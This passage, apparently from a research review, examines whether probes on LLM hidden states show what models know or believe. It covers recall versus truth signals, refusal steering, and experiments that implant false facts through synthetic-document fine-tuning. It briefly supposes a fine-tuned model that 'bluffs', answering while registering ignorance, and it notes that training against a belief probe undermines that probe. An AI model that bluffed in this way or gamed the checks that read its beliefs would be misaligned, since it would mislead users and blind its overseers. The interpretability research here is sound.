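A model can recall something about a person and still be wrong. It might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together, or give Portland as an obscure person's birthplace without using any stored information about them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether hidden states distinguish these two kinds of error from correct answers.

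The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the name in the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. These errors depended on what the model had stored about the name. They called the other errors unassociated, and these made up 84% of Llama's wrong answers. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

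| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The researchers conclude mainly from these figures that hidden states reflect recall and carry little information about truth. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers arises because the sorting rule selects errors that depend heavily on the name. But the researchers found the same similarity when they corrupted the hidden states of the name or the last token instead of blocking attention.

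Refusal training had the same limit. After being trained to decline unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new ones. It declined associated errors at nearly the same rate as questions it had previously answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new ones.

Despite these results, a probe may still partly separate known facts from unknown ones, because it only has to detect whether the model has an answer, not whether that answer is true. For the least popular names, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, which the probes detect well. Batkin would probably fall into this group. The signal is less reliable when the model lacks one particular fact about a famous person, because the model can recall many other facts about them. On this evidence, a low probe score indicates ignorance more reliably than a high score indicates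 knowledge.

Even the low scores may mean little more than that a name is obscure. A count of Wikipedia page views separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, only 0.06 below the best probe. In Mistral, page views did slightly better than the probe on the name (0.84 against 0.81).

Probes for truth also do worse on realistic test sets. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment with a small neural network as the probe. The original test included crude falsehoods, such as the claim that zebras fly. At the best layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe's average accuracy fell from 83% on that test to 77% on one whose false statements were plausible to the model.

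The researchers then built a test from the models' own answers. They asked Llama 2 7B and the older OPT-6.7B each trivia question ten times, and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. The probe had to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Its average accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every layer tested, and adjusting the cut-off did not improve it.

This is strong evidence against a general truth detector in these two models, but little evidence for or against a known/unknown signal. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model half knew, so right and wrong answers came from the same questions. Even a signal that showed perfectly how well the model knew each question would have been almost useless for telling the two apart.

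### The model's own memory or a hard question

A probe might succeed because some questions are hard for every model. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that had read the same question. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a text-embedding model.

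On three sets of factual questions, Llama's and Qwen's own hidden states were no better than the best alternative at predicting each model's answers, with differences in AUROC between −0.012 and +0.002. Gemma's own hidden states had an advantage of about 0.02, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers, so Gemma may just represent questions better in general.

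Ashuach and colleagues identified a flaw in this comparison. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Gemma can predict whether Llama will answer correctly by detecting whether Gemma can. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right.

The model's own hidden states then had an advantage on factual questions. Averaged over layers, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034, and it was statistically significant for all three models on all three question sets. It was absent in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, where models retrieve stored facts. There was no such advantage on mathematics questions. A fourth, larger model, Qwen 3 32B, followed the same pattern on two of the factual sets but had no advantage on the third.

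Very little signal remains after removing shared difficulty. The published differences imply that probes on a model's own hidden states had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions when averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer. Kadavath and colleagues found a similarly small gap when they compared two models on questions that only one of them could answer.

However, a signal based on shared difficulty could support a belief about one's own knowledge. Someone who has never heard of Michael Batkin can correctly conclude from his apparent obscurity that they don't know his birthplace. A probe can't show whether a model draws that conclusion or only represents the obscurity.

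Fine-tuning on unknown facts can separate a signal that depends on the model's memory from one that depends on how well known a person is, because it teaches the model people's birthplaces without making those people any less obscure in the wider world. The first kind of signal should rise for these people and stay low for held-out ones, while the second should stay low for both. Fine-tuning also makes the trained names more familiar to the model, so researchers would need a comparison group whose names appear in the training data without their birthplaces.

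The strength of the signal also differs between model families. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with the best of several predictors that used only the question's wording, subject or expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 questions, a probe for correct answers in Qwen 3 1.7B was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying popularity, the improvement was 4 points for that model, 6 for Qwen 3 4B and 25 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the number of parameters doesn't explain Llama's larger improvement.

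The Llama probe also met the standard of uniformity fairly well. When Kazei moved it between three question sets without refitting it, it kept about 81% of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome. The Qwen and Gemma probes lost most of theirs. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained the model to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen 3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable. If this training strengthened the signal, rewarding the opposite behaviour might weaken it. But the three model families also differ in many other ways.

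### Whether the model uses the signal

Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments are the best evidence that a chat model uses a signal for unfamiliar names when it declines. Kazei's steering results show why testing whether a model uses a signal must be separate from measuring a probe's accuracy. Kazei fitted one probe for correct answers and another to predict whether Qwen 3 1.7B was about to decline or give a wrong answer. The second probe beat the text-only predictors by 7.4 points. Kazei then pushed the hidden state along each probe's direction just before the reply began.

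Pushing the hidden state along this direction, by slightly less than the hidden state's own length, made 97% of the previously wrong replies open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only 30% became actual refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced about as many refusals. A somewhat stronger push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers but left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, with little effect on the stored facts.

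The signal that changes Qwen's behaviour may track dates rather than ignorance. All 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions mentioned a year. Qwen answered two thirds of the obscure questions about earlier events wrongly but never declined one. The signal that predicts correct answers, which should be closer to the model's knowledge, had no comparable effect when Kazei pushed the model along that direction. To support a claim about belief, a single signal would have to both predict correct answers and change behaviour.

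A large gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's behaviour is also easy to misread as a sign that the model knows when it can't answer but rarely says so. In an informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe separated the answerable from the unanswerable questions in SelfAware with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

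The results fit poorly with the idea that the model relied on this signal to decide when to decline. The experiment scored each question along the direction from the average unanswerable question to the average answerable one, so lower scores mean "more unanswerable". The unanswerable questions that the model declined should therefore have scored lower than those it answered, but they scored higher, averaging −1.47 against −1.82. The model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the share of unanswerable questions it declined.

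A likely explanation is that the probe detects the type of question. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include matters of opinion and hypothetical cases, while its answerable ones come from sources such as trivia sets. A chat model may discuss speculative questions but decline a trivia question whose answer it hasn't learned. Declining would be correct, even though the experiment counts it as an error. The same caution applies to Shi and colleagues' probes for false premises.

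### Could a model bluff?

The standard of use is a problem for the hypothesis that fine-tuning changed the model's answering policy. If the surviving signal affects neither the answer nor anything else, there is little reason to call it a belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

A contestant who bluffs in a quiz still believes that they don't know the answer. We can say so because they would turn down a large bet on the answer, and would look it up if they could. We would need similar signs to say the same of a fine-tuned model. It might name a town for Batkin when asked directly, but consult a database if one were available, or accept a correction about him more readily than one about a familiar person.

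Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model passed a weak version of this test, since it still declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones. Fu and colleagues' model did worse. After fine-tuning, its judgements of whether it could answer held-out questions were barely better than chance. Neither study tested whether a model that always answers would still look things up when it lacks the answer.

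### Models trained on false facts

Researchers who try to change a model's beliefs on purpose have run broader tests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it defended the claim when challenged.

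A probe fitted to the trained model using ordinary true and false statements classed the new falsehood as true and the original fact as false for most claims. The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers got similar probe results without any training, by describing the false claim persuasively in the prompt. But the prompted model often abandoned the claim when they told it to answer according to what it really believed or had another model argue against the claim. The model trained on documents usually maintained it. This kind of probe result therefore doesn't show whether a belief will withstand scrutiny.

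In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues searched for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one for most of the false claims, but not for the most plausible ones. They warn that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that can be separated this way. Their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that wording. A new probe fitted after fine-tuning on unknown facts could also pick up traces of the training text's wording rather than what the model believes.

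*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* compares probe scores before and after similar training in two smaller Llama 3 models. The scores run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The last column gives scores for related statements that would be more likely if the false claim were true.

| False claim | Model | Claim before | Change in claim | Change in related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
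| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| New dwarf planet found in 2024 | 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| New dwarf planet found in 2024 | 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

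The probe's score for the claim rose in every run. Scores for related statements also rose in all three runs with the smaller model, though scores for unrelated statements changed too. With the larger model, scores for related statements rose in only one run. The claim about a dwarf planet scored 0.94 in the smaller model before that model had seen the documents about it. A high score from this probe is therefore weak evidence of belief, and the change after training is more informative.

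Training on false claims also brought the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements closer together. In the 8B model, the gap shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and it still shrank when the researcher fitted a new probe after training. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false claims were not the only cause.

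These experiments show that fine-tuning can change what a probe measures and that the probe can detect the change. That makes the success of Shi and colleagues' transferred probes more informative, although it doesn't rule out a shift past the old threshold.

Such evidence depends on keeping the probe out of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, warn that training a model against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. A developer who trained a model until a probe classified Batkin as unknown would need other evidence that the repair had worked.

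The comparison with unknown facts fails in several ways. A false claim in these experiments appears in tens of thousands of documents, while an unknown birthplace may appear in a single question and answer. The probe also tests a claim the model has just learned, whereas the dispute over unknown facts is about people like Batkin, whose birthplace was never in the training data. The model might name Leeds in one reply and York in the next, and a truth probe would then have no particular claim to test.

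The related statements are more like the held-out questions because the model never trained on them directly, but their content connects them to the false claim. The question about Batkin's birthplace shares only its form with the birthplace questions in the training data. If an effect spread from those questions to Batkin's, the model would have changed how it treats a whole type of question, a change these experiments did not measure.

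Their closest result concerns invented events dated after the end of the model's training data. Before training on documents about these events, Llama 3.3 70B declined half of the open-ended questions about them, often because the events came after its cut-off. After training, it declined 20%. Some drop in refusals was appropriate, since the documents covered those events. Slocum and colleagues did not report whether the model also became more likely to answer questions about recent events that the documents never mentioned.
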